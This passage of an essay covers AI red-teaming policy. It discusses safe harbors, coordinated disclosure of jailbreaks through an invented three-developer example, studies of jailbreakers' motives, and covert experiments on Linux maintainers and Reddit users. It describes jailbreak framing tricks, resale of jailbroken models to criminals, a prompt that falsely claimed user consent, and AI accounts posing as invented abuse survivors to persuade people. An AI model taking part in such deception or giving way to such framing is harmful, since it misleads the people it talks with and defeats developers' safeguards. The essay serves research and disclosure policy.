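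That reply works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions. A developer may have only minutes to decide whether to cut off a person who is extracting dangerous instructions, and can't wait for a report that might arrive next week. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbor. They suggest letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance and give them access keys, so that a developer could trace any misuse to the organization that vouched for the user. A developer that refused could instead offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

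Anthropic already uses a simpler form of identification in its public bounty, where participants must register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to their requests. A developer could ask model testers to do the same. With such a label, the developer would have the tester's purpose on record before testing began, much as with a dated plan, and would know whom to contact before closing the account.

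*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes conditions for professional auditors, who would get access to confidential information about a company's models and practices. It recommends safe harbors for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't choose an auditor for being lenient. The paper notes that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

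Outsiders could check most of these conditions after an audit. The proposal is less useful to a hobbyist with a chatbot account, who has no confidential access and is unlikely to seek accreditation. It would be more realistic to require a hobbyist to keep a complete log, limit the number of attempts and report the findings promptly, and a reviewer could check these conditions just as easily.

Written terms show what a company has promised or threatened, but not how it behaves. Davidson and colleagues describe how Grok users were still creating sexualized images of women and children without consent in January 2026, although xAI had said it would suspend people who did so. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting plagiarism. Developers could make their enforcement easier to judge by publishing how many accounts they suspend for jailbreaking, how many of those users appeal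 as researchers, and how many get their accounts back.

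## When and how a tester should publish a flaw

A tester who finds a real flaw has to decide whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Security researchers have argued over three options: staying silent, publishing everything at once (full disclosure), and telling the owner first and the public after an agreed time or a repair (coordinated disclosure). Coordinated disclosure is now normal for ordinary software. Its rules assume that the owner can repair the flaw and that a description of the flaw isn't itself a working attack, but both assumptions often fail for AI models.

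### Silence, full disclosure and the compromise

The argument for silence is that attackers can't use a flaw they haven't heard of. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, offered some evidence for this in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Over the previous year, five computer worms had caused billions of dollars of damage. All exploited flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code and even the file names. Culp argued that such instructions don't help defenders, because an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. Publication hadn't frightened people into patching either. Some patches had been available for a year when the worms struck, but few people had installed them.

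Supporters of full disclosure reply that vendors ignored private reports. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security writer Bruce Schneier adds that companies sometimes threatened the researchers with legal action. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical", and they started making repairs only once researchers published the details. Schneier attributes this to economic incentives. A flaw mostly hurts users, so the company treats it as a publicity problem, and publication makes that problem worse.

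Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had a similar experience. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Culp and Schneier agreed more than the titles of their essays suggest. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then describe the flaw without explaining how to exploit it. Schneier also thought it was a good idea to give the vendor a head start, but only as long as the vendor faced the threat of full publication. They mainly disagreed about what should happen when the vendor doesn't release a patch, and the usual answer has been to give the vendor a deadline.

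### Forty-five days, ninety days

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, adopted a 45-day limit in October 2000. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, even if the vendor has no patch. It can move the date if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is unusually serious or trivial. Some critics thought 45 days was too long. Government Technology quoted one, Alan Paller, as saying that waiting for a vendor's fix "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days.

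Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install it. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes at once, though it may give a 14-day extension to a vendor that commits to releasing a fix within that time. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

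In July 2025 Google Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. The announcements contain no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often stalls between companies. For instance, a chip maker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use it haven't yet passed the repair on to their customers. An early notice lets the phone makers start asking about the fix. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page shows that it was still posting these notices in November 2026.

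Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter now that AI models find flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 1, 2027, Anthropic will aim to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Its previous deadline was 90 days.

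### Does publication speed up repairs?

The best-known measurement supports Schneier. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used flaws from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after the flaws became public. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of patching each flaw per day, it would take about 69 days to patch half of them. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27 days.

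This study was observational, and researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. A blog post, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), reanalyzed data the team had released for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws took longer to patch than private ones. The post suggests that researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors repair those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private flaws took about 35% longer to patch.

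That conclusion is shaky. The post itself calls the statistical model very poor. The coefficient for private reporting is also positive on average, which in models of this type would normally mean that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. The post therefore adds little support for either side.

Project Zero's own record is encouraging. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 flaws under its deadline and published only 95 of them without a patch. But vendors may hurry more for Google than for an unknown tester, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. All these figures also concern software that the vendor knew how to repair.

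### Where the rules stop fitting AI

Suppose a tester discovers that a chatbot will answer a forbidden request if it is written as a damaged computer file. Under Project Zero's rules, the tester would first tell the vendor, but the same trick may work on other developers' models, and they would need to know too. By default, Project Zero shares its reports only with the vendor responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. A tester who did the same with a jailbreak would leave the other developers exposed.

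The next step is to wait for a patch, which may never come. The developer might train the model to refuse this trick and find that a slightly different one works. If the developer has released the model for download, it can't recall the copies. A deadline can hurry a slow company, but it won't help if nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

A tester may also be unsure whether a flaw calls for secrecy. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes two kinds of flaw in its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A security vulnerability is widely agreed to be undesirable, would give malicious users real help, and has a feasible technical fix. Jailbreaks that work on almost any request can qualify. Transluce tells the developer about security vulnerabilities first and generally publishes within 60 days. Most harmful text, such as hate speech or manipulative answers, counts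 as a behavioral flaw, and Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any warning. If a rental chatbot steers people by race, for example, secrecy doesn't protect anyone from attackers, and it keeps renters from choosing another website.

The last step is to publish the details. Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that its reports typically reveal only one part of an attack, and that turning them into a working attack takes skill and money. A jailbreak, by contrast, is usually a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Sometimes the model's answer is also dangerous. A tester can't publish a nerve agent recipe to prove that a model gives them out, and if a model produces images of child sexual abuse, even sending them to the developer as evidence may be a crime.

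### One report for everybody

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs, and a coordinating body to pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre had led the proposal for an AI safe harbor a year earlier. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how reports could be tagged so that organizations can subscribe to the tags they need. Meta might subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to the tag for flaws that affect cybersecurity.

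These measures would deal with the problem of many developers and the problem of harmful text, but wouldn't produce a missing patch or make a jailbreak safe to publish.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 places to report AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The team then built a single form, with six required fields, that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report.

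OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design of the reporting form, and several of the organizations involved have committed to connecting their systems to it. The form is open-source and had a public demo in 2026. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form delivers the report, but a coordinating body or someone else still has to check the finding, chase a developer who doesn't answer and settle a publication date. CERT/CC does this for software and accepts reports of vulnerabilities in AI systems, but it probably wouldn't handle a report about a chatbot's racist advice.

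### Three developers, one of them silent

Suppose the damaged-file trick works on models from three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The tester confirms it with 20 requests that the models should refuse but whose answers are fairly harmless. The tester doesn't ask for weapons instructions, because the developers can test those requests themselves.

On day 0 the tester sends all three the same report. It contains the full prompt, the version of each model, whether the tester used the website or a programming interface, how often the trick worked, and a publication date 60 days away. The tester also notes in it that other companies are affected, so that none publishes the prompt as soon as its own model is safe. A tester who works under bounty terms should read those terms before writing to the other companies. Anthropic's, for example, restrict what researchers may tell third parties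 before the company confirms in writing, though they leave some room to report similar flaws.

By day 15, Alder and Birch have replied but Cedar hasn't. The tester tries a second address at Cedar and asks CERT/CC for help. When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it also turns to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish after 45 days. If CERT/CC writes to Cedar on day 15, its planned publication date is also day 60.

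Alder installs a filter on day 40. The tester still publishes nothing, because the prompt works on the other two models.

On day 60, Birch is testing a repair and asks for two more weeks. The tester agrees, as Project Zero would for a vendor that had committed to a date. Cedar still has not replied, so the tester publishes a short notice with Cedar's name, the general type of flaw, how often the attack succeeded and the dates of the unanswered messages, but leaves out the prompt. A school that uses Cedar's model can now add its own filter or switch to another company.

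Birch finishes on day 74. The tester then explains roughly why the trick worked, leaving out the detail a reader would need to rebuild it. The tester also keeps a few variants private, to check later whether the repairs hold. Transluce reserves the right to hold back some attack text for the same reason.

If Cedar does nothing, the tester faces a hard decision about whether to publish the prompt. Schneier's history suggests that Cedar will call the flaw theoretical until someone publishes the prompt. But the people who might be hurt by misuse of the model have no influence over Cedar, and many have never used its product. It seems better to let CERT/CC or another evaluator reproduce the attack and confirm publicly that it works. That puts less pressure on Cedar than full disclosure would, and Cedar might still do nothing.

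If the three chatbots were instead giving patients dangerous doses, the tester should warn the public as soon as the result was solid. Patients could protect themselves immediately, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from the warning. Cedar's silence would be a reason to publish sooner.

### When the report itself does the damage

All these rules assume that a private report helps the person who receives it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, received so many worthless AI-written reports that the project ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Before that, according to LWN, he required anyone filing a report to disclose any use of AI, but after the first few reports people no longer owned up to it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg blamed people more than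 AI, because a model makes reports easy to submit and people hoping for a payout will keep submitting them.

*curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a roundup of coverage, notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The worthless AI-assisted reports did harm because somebody had to read each one to find that out. If a person can generate a report in a minute and a maintainer needs an hour to reject it, one person can use up a month of a volunteer's time in an evening.

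Large companies had the same problem. GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*) reported that Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program because invalid ones had overwhelmed the reviewers.

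Even genuine findings can arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws. Many of the reports may have been recent, so the gap doesn't show that maintainers ignored them. Anthropic has a person check each finding, labels the ones that AI discovered, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. A tester with a single jailbreak can take the same care by repeating the attack, checking that the model should have refused, and searching for earlier reports of it.

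### What the reporting reveals about the tester

How a tester discloses a flaw is useful evidence of good faith. Someone who wants a laugh has reason to publish immediately, because staying silent for 60 days gives somebody else time to post the joke first. The developer can also check whether the report contained enough detail to reproduce the flaw and whether the tester answered questions about it. Auernheimer, by contrast, was emailing journalists while Spitler's program was still collecting addresses.

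Failing to report a flaw before publishing it is weaker evidence of bad faith, especially with AI. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw, and they think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media. A student who posts a jailbreak the day they discover it may not know that anyone would want an email first. If the developer asks them to take the prompt down and they repost it with a joke, that is stronger evidence of bad faith.

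A patient troll can follow every rule. The troll could report a jailbreak that no developer knows how to fix, wait out the 60 days, and then publish the cruelest output the model would give about a named private person. This would meet the requirements for notice and timing, but an invented name would show the flaw just as clearly.

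## Why people attack AI models, in interviews and experiments

A troll who follows every disclosure rule may differ from an honest tester only in motive, and the simplest way to learn about motives is to ask. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The study, published in PLOS ONE in 2025, is the best record of who was jailbreaking chatbots in those first months and why.

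### Twenty-eight early jailbreakers

The researchers approached the people who posted most about jailbreaking on Twitter, Slack and Discord, then asked each of them who else to interview. The interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. They had no common name for what they were doing. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming and two called it jailbreaking, while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". The researchers chose "red teaming".

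More than half of the participants attacked models for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one of them said. Many were curious, including one who would get trapped in a sort of trance for an hour or two, trying variations on a question they hadn't meant to ask. Many also worried about the technology, and one wanted people to understand that OpenAI's chief executive didn't have it under control. Others wanted an audience. One participant's tweet of ChatGPT rewriting "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached 100,000 people. Some already did this work for a living, and one who didn't said "I want somebody to hire me to do this".

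Several people treated attacking AI models as a game with a set goal, such as getting a recipe for methamphetamine, instructions for raising the dead or a plan to turn the world into paper clips, and a troll could enjoy the same games.

### Is red teaming never malicious?

Inie and colleagues list non-malicious intent among the five defining features of red teaming. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* page turned this into "never malicious", which is closer to a rule for using the term than a discovery about the people who attack AI models. The researchers accept that people can jailbreak a model with bad intent, but they don't count that as red teaming, nor do they count attacks that people keep to themselves. The definition would have excluded a participant who confessed to planning a fraud, so that person couldn't have counted as evidence against the claim.

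The recruiting made such a confession unlikely anyway. People who post their attacks publicly and then agree to a recorded video call probably aren't using those attacks to commit crimes, and Inie and colleagues concede that participants were unlikely to disclose anything illegal. Participants also cared how they came across. One who had talked about subjugating AIs asked the researchers to keep the remark anonymous. The researchers invited another interviewee, who knew the subject well, to help analyze the interviews, so one of the three people interpreting the answers had also given some of them.

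Some people jailbreak models for worse reasons. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reports on Kriminal, a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. According to research by ThreatDown, it resells jailbroken access to Grok. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes a commercial attack tool that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built on jailbroken Claude models. "Pentest" is short for penetration test, which normally means a break-in that the owner has ordered, so a professional-sounding label doesn't guarantee good intent.

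The interviews are still good evidence against treating every jailbreaker as a criminal. They can't show what share of jailbreakers mean harm, and the researchers didn't design them to.

### Later studies, with different people

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) is the best source on how common jailbreaking is. It reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Grosse and Ebert avoided the word "jailbreak" and asked whether people had ever tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately refused to give. A little over a quarter (231 people) said they had.

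Three motives were about equally common among the 231 people: 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information. These groups overlap, since 65 people gave two of these reasons and 38 gave all three. One person said the chatbot had misread a request and added, "I was doing nothing wrong." Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often describe this behavior better than "jailbreaking".

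The survey offered three motives, none of which covered wanting to upset or defraud somebody, and the option "specific information" could mean a medical question or a bomb recipe. But it reached ordinary users who had never posted a jailbreak, and fun was about as common a motive among them as among the enthusiasts of 2022.

People who red-team professionally give different reasons. The 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had seen Reddit users sharing jailbreaks, entered a competition, needed to check models against the EU's AI Act, or wanted to fix the flaws they found. Fun isn't among the main motives the researchers list. This may reflect the sample more than any change in people since 2022, because 15 of the 22 were PhD students, who would naturally describe a research project. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

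Money has also become a more common reason. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a program in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model's defenses. Applicants could describe themselves as newcomers to jailbreaking, part-time hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters, and a fair number were full-time. A full-time bounty hunter might do the work very well even if they find it tedious.

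Fun is therefore weak evidence of trolling. Suppose 10 of every 100 people who jailbreak a chatbot are trolls, and all 10 do it for fun. If the other 90 resemble the people in the British survey, about 47 of them do it for fun too. Learning that someone does it for fun then raises the chance that they are a troll from 10% to about 18% (10 in 57). The figure of 10 trolls is invented, but fun would still be weak evidence if the number were any other small one.

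### What trolls enjoy

Psychologists have linked trolling to sadism, a tendency to enjoy hurting people. In *Trolls just want to have fun* (2014), Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus gave personality questionnaires to Americans recruited online and asked what they most enjoyed doing in comment sections. Of 418 people, 5.6% chose trolling. They scored higher on sadism than the others, but the difference was small (d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation) and was based on about two dozen trolls.

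A second study, of 188 Canadian students and 609 Americans, measured trolling by agreement with four statements, including "I have sent people to shock websites for the lulz". Sadism correlated strongly with agreement (r = 0.68). Among the roughly 80 people who answered questions about their own online commenting, sadism also correlated with enjoying trolling (r = 0.52), but not with enjoying chat or debate.

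The 0.68 correlation is probably somewhat inflated. One item on the sadism scale was "I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others", which is close to a definition of trolling, so the two questionnaires partly measured the same thing. But this overlap can't explain all of it, because the items about physically hurting people correlated with trolling almost as strongly (r = 0.62). All the answers were self-reported, and people who like to provoke others may have exaggerated theirs to shock the researchers.

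Follow-up research has mostly supported the link between sadism and trolling. Buckels, Trapnell and colleagues (2018) found that sadism still predicted trolling after they accounted for aggression and other antisocial traits. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Constructing the cyber-troll* (2021) summarizes another study in which sadism, psychopathy and a low tendency to share other people's feelings all predicted trolling. The results for psychopathy are less consistent, because in 2014 it added little once the researchers had accounted for sadism.

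The 2018 study also found that trolls play down the harm they cause. In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, the same team names this and sadistic pleasure as two personal factors that make trolling appealing. A troll could easily play down harm by saying "I was only testing it", and might even believe it.

None of this research involved attacks on AI models. A sadist needs somebody to suffer, but most of the early jailbreakers were amused by the model's answers. One of them wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters and found it hilarious when the model had them discuss their feelings and hug. The same person thought it was no big deal to make a private chatbot say something rude if nobody else saw it, but said of social media bots that could be tricked into insulting other people, "now you're trolling people indirectly through a bot". So it's more useful to ask whether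 the fun depended on somebody else being hurt than whether the person had fun, and someone who keeps a slur private has at least shown that it didn't.

Researchers have also defined trolling and red teaming so that they barely overlap. Buckels and colleagues define trolling as having "no apparent instrumental purpose", while Inie and colleagues define red teaming as free of malice. Neither definition fits a person who wants both to humiliate a company and to get its chatbot fixed, although such people are the hardest to judge.

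### Ordinary people in a bad mood

Personality is only part of the explanation. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment in which 667 Americans took a five-minute quiz and then commented on a news article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton. Half got an easy quiz. The other half got a very hard one, averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, and learned that they had done worse than average. Under the article, participants saw three earlier comments, which were either civil or abusive.

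| | Civil earlier comments | Abusive earlier comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% troll posts | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

In the researchers' statistical model, a bad mood raised the odds of a troll post by 89%, and abusive earlier comments raised them by 68%. The researchers assigned people to the conditions, so inborn cruelty can't explain the differences.

The researchers included in the 35% any post that was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger, "whether intentional or not". One of their examples is a remark that Ted Cruz had a good chance of becoming president. They also paid people to comment and required at least one post from each. The experiment therefore shows that circumstances make people ruder and less relevant, but not that a hard quiz makes them plan a deception for fun.

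Cheng and colleagues then examined 16.5 million comments on CNN's website and found that 26% of the posts readers flagged came from people with no flagged posts in earlier discussions. After writing a flagged post, people were most likely to write another within about five minutes, and the likelihood gradually fell as they waited longer. The delay itself may not be what helps, because people with more self-control may wait longer.

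If AI testers respond in the same way, which none of these studies examined, a person's intent could change during a single evening. Somebody might start by wondering whether a chatbot will give bad medical advice, get annoyed by its refusals, open a group chat where friends are posting slurs from the same chatbot, and finish by posting a worse one. Having set out to test the chatbot would be a poor defense of that last post. Judges have to assess intent when a statute requires it, but a moderator or developer can often judge each act separately.

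### Signs that could stand in for intent

Suppose a parcel company's chatbot gives out a stranger's address when a customer mistypes a tracking number. The customer notices and does it again on purpose. Nobody else can know what the customer wants, but the customer's actions over the next few hours leave evidence.

Someone who wants a flaw fixed has a reason to keep notes on the exact messages, the times and the failed attempts, while a troll mainly needs the funniest line. But missing notes are weak evidence that an amateur is trolling, because most of the early jailbreakers kept no structured records, though many thought they should. Notes are also the easiest sign of legitimate testing to fake. A language model can write a plausible log in a minute, and a genuine log can leave out the conversations that look bad. The company can check a log against its server records, but only for the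 accounts it knows about.

Taking little suggests legitimate testing, since two addresses are enough to prove the flaw. Someone who collects 5,000 probably wants the addresses or a headline. But a dishonest customer could fake restraint by showing the company two addresses and keeping the rest, or by collecting them through a second account. With attacks on a model there is often no data to take, so restraint means choosing the mildest output that demonstrates the failure. A troll can fake this too, by reporting a mild output after sending friends a cruel one.

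A prompt report is harder to fake than a log, because a thief who reports a hole the same evening risks having the company close it before they can use it again. A thief can still copy everything first and report afterwards, or rush out a report on realizing that the company has noticed. Investigators should therefore compare the time of the report with the first sign that the customer could have known about an investigation. Somebody who sells jailbreaks might also report one that has stopped working and keep others that still work.

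Every extra address a tester obtains exposes another of the parcel company's customers, so an honest tester stops quickly. But a low number of attempts can be a misleading sign of honesty when the question is how often a model fails, because a troll who wants one screenshot can stop sooner than the pharmacy tester, who planned 60 conversations. A troll can also fake keeping to a planned limit, for instance by stopping on one account and passing the trick to a group chat.

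A troll who really did all four of these things would lose most of the fun of trolling. The serious risk is that the customer has hidden something, such as copies of the data or another account.

The company can reduce that risk by asking the customer for a written list of every account they used, any data they still hold and everyone who received the trick. An honest amateur who kept no notes can still answer most of this from memory, while a dishonest one has to confess or lie in writing. A lie about a second account is much easier to disprove than a lie about motive.

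## Experiments on online communities without their consent

Two teams of university researchers have deceived online communities in ways that would get an ordinary troll banned. A team at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to Linux developers under false names in 2020, and a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts with invented life stories on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. Neither team seems to have done it for amusement, and both meant to publish their findings. The arguments that followed were mostly about consent and whether the deception was necessary.

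### Flawed patches under false names

Linux is an open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can email its developers a proposed change to the code, called a patch, and the maintainers of that part of the code decide whether to accept it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could abuse this openness. They studied "hypocrite commits", their term for small patches that fix a minor problem while quietly introducing a new bug.

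In August 2020 the team sent maintainers five patches from two Gmail accounts with false identities. The Linux news site LWN traced what happened to each, in an article that destinyland quoted at length in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One patch was an ordinary bug fix that the researchers sent from the wrong account by mistake. Of the other four, which were part of the study, three contained real bugs. Maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the bug. The researchers meant the fourth to be harmful too, but they made a mistake and the patch was valid.

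Accounts differ on whether Linux accepted any of the patches. Early coverage, such as CNX Software's *PhD students willfully committed known malicious changes to mainline Linux* (2021), gave the impression that sabotaged code had reached the kernel, the core of the system. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then reviewed the university's contributions and found no deliberately buggy code in the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. The remaining disagreement is about the valid patch. The university maintained in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) that reviewers had stopped all four patches, but IEEE S&P's program committee (2021), which had accepted the team's paper for its conference, found that Linux had accepted the valid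 one. On either account, none of the three bugs reached users.

The conference's reviewers had ranked the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. In November 2020 the researchers tweeted the abstract, and several people objected that the team had experimented on humans. The conference chairs asked the researchers to resolve the matter with their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study wasn't human-subjects research and so fell outside its jurisdiction, and the chairs kept the paper in the program.

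The dispute grew much larger in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent in patches based on an experimental bug-finding tool. The patches were poor but sent in good faith. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were part of the same experiment, banned the university from contributing and proposed removing 190 of its earlier patches. More than 80 developers helped re-review the university's code, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Most of the patches were found to be acceptable, but LWN counted 42 still due for removal.

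The loss of trust did the most harm. Three bad patches had wasted the time of some maintainers, including a reviewer who tried to mentor the supposed newcomer. Once developers knew about the deception, they also had to doubt years of honest work from the same university. Kroah-Hartman's mistaken guess was partly to blame. In a reply to the advisory board's report on the kernel mailing list, Machek (2021) pointed out that the university had deceived nobody in 2021 and asked whether Linux owed it an apology too.

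The researchers apologized on April 24, 2021, for making the community a subject of research "without its knowledge or permission" (Slashdot, *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*). They withdrew the paper before the program committee could vote on retracting it.

The program committee published its statement anyway. Its members still disagreed about whether the maintainers had directly been human subjects, but concluded that the study had violated the Menlo principles. They thought a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have produced equal or better science with much less risk. They also found some of the paper's descriptions misleading and its evidence unconvincing.

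Three patches are too few to show how often maintainers accept bad ones. If maintainers reject all three, the true acceptance rate could be anything from zero to about 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3), at 95% confidence). Sending enough patches to narrow that range would have meant deceiving many more people. A kernel developer commenting on LWN's *An update on the UMN affair* (2021) asked why the patches had to be malicious, since an accidental bug is presumably just as hard to spot. The developer wrote that research into what makes reviewers careless would be very valuable, but would take real experimental design.

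### Invented lives on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its writer a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team broke that rule by posting 1,783 AI-written comments from dozens of accounts, and collected 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

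The team tried three kinds of comment. One was generic, one imitated the forum's usual style, and one was tailored to the person who had started the discussion. For the tailored comments, another AI model guessed that person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. In the prompt, the team falsely told that model that the users had "provided informed consent". They may have done this to stop the model from refusing, as a jailbreaker would.

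The accounts also posed as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described what happened when he was 15, in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Others posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, so they presumably reviewed and approved the invented survivor's story.

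The researchers told the moderators about the study only after they had collected the data. They apologized for breaking the rule on AI comments, but argued that the topic's "high societal importance" made the study crucial. They also said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) collected reactions to the study. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. The moderators complained to the researchers' university, which formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress.

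Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then wrote that the company was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the team, 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers decided not to publish. The university announced an investigation and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced a lawsuit or settlement since, and the researchers' names have not been officially disclosed.

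The Zurich researchers' anonymity weakens any comparison with civil disobedience. Forum members also had much the same experience as Hardaker's horse group, whose members gave trolls sincere advice. The researchers wanted data rather than amusement, but a person who confided in the fake survivor couldn't have known that, and would probably feel just as foolish on finding out.

### What 137 deltas can show

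The Decoder reports success rates of 18% for the personalized comments, 17% for the generic ones, and about 3% for human commenters. The AI rates can't simply be deltas divided by comments, because 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is less than 8%, and even the weakest of the three approaches reportedly did better than that. The researchers must have excluded some comments or counted in another way.

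The bigger problem is that the human rate didn't come from a control group. The researchers compared the AI with whoever happened to comment, whereas a controlled experiment would have randomly assigned suitable discussions to get a reply from either the AI or a recruited person. Some of the commenters may have written one line, arrived late or not cared about winning, so a rate six times theirs doesn't mean that AI is six times as persuasive as a person who is trying.

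The AI accounts could also invent personal experiences, which honest members can't do. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the planned prompts told the model not to lie about facts but let it make up a persona with a past. The result might therefore show only that debaters who invent a moving life story are more persuasive than debaters who stick to their own, whether or not they are AI.

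A delta is also a polite public acknowledgment from someone who came to hear the other side. It doesn't show that the person still held the new view a month later, or that the comment would have persuaded someone less open to changing their mind.

Some of the findings remain valid without a control group. AI accounts argued on a well-moderated forum for four months and earned 137 deltas, and members reportedly didn't notice, which is useful information for anyone who runs a forum. The study also compared different AI approaches. Guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts was among the most invasive parts of the study, yet it seems to have gained the researchers only about one percentage point over generic comments, a difference that could easily be chance.

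### What ethics approval was worth

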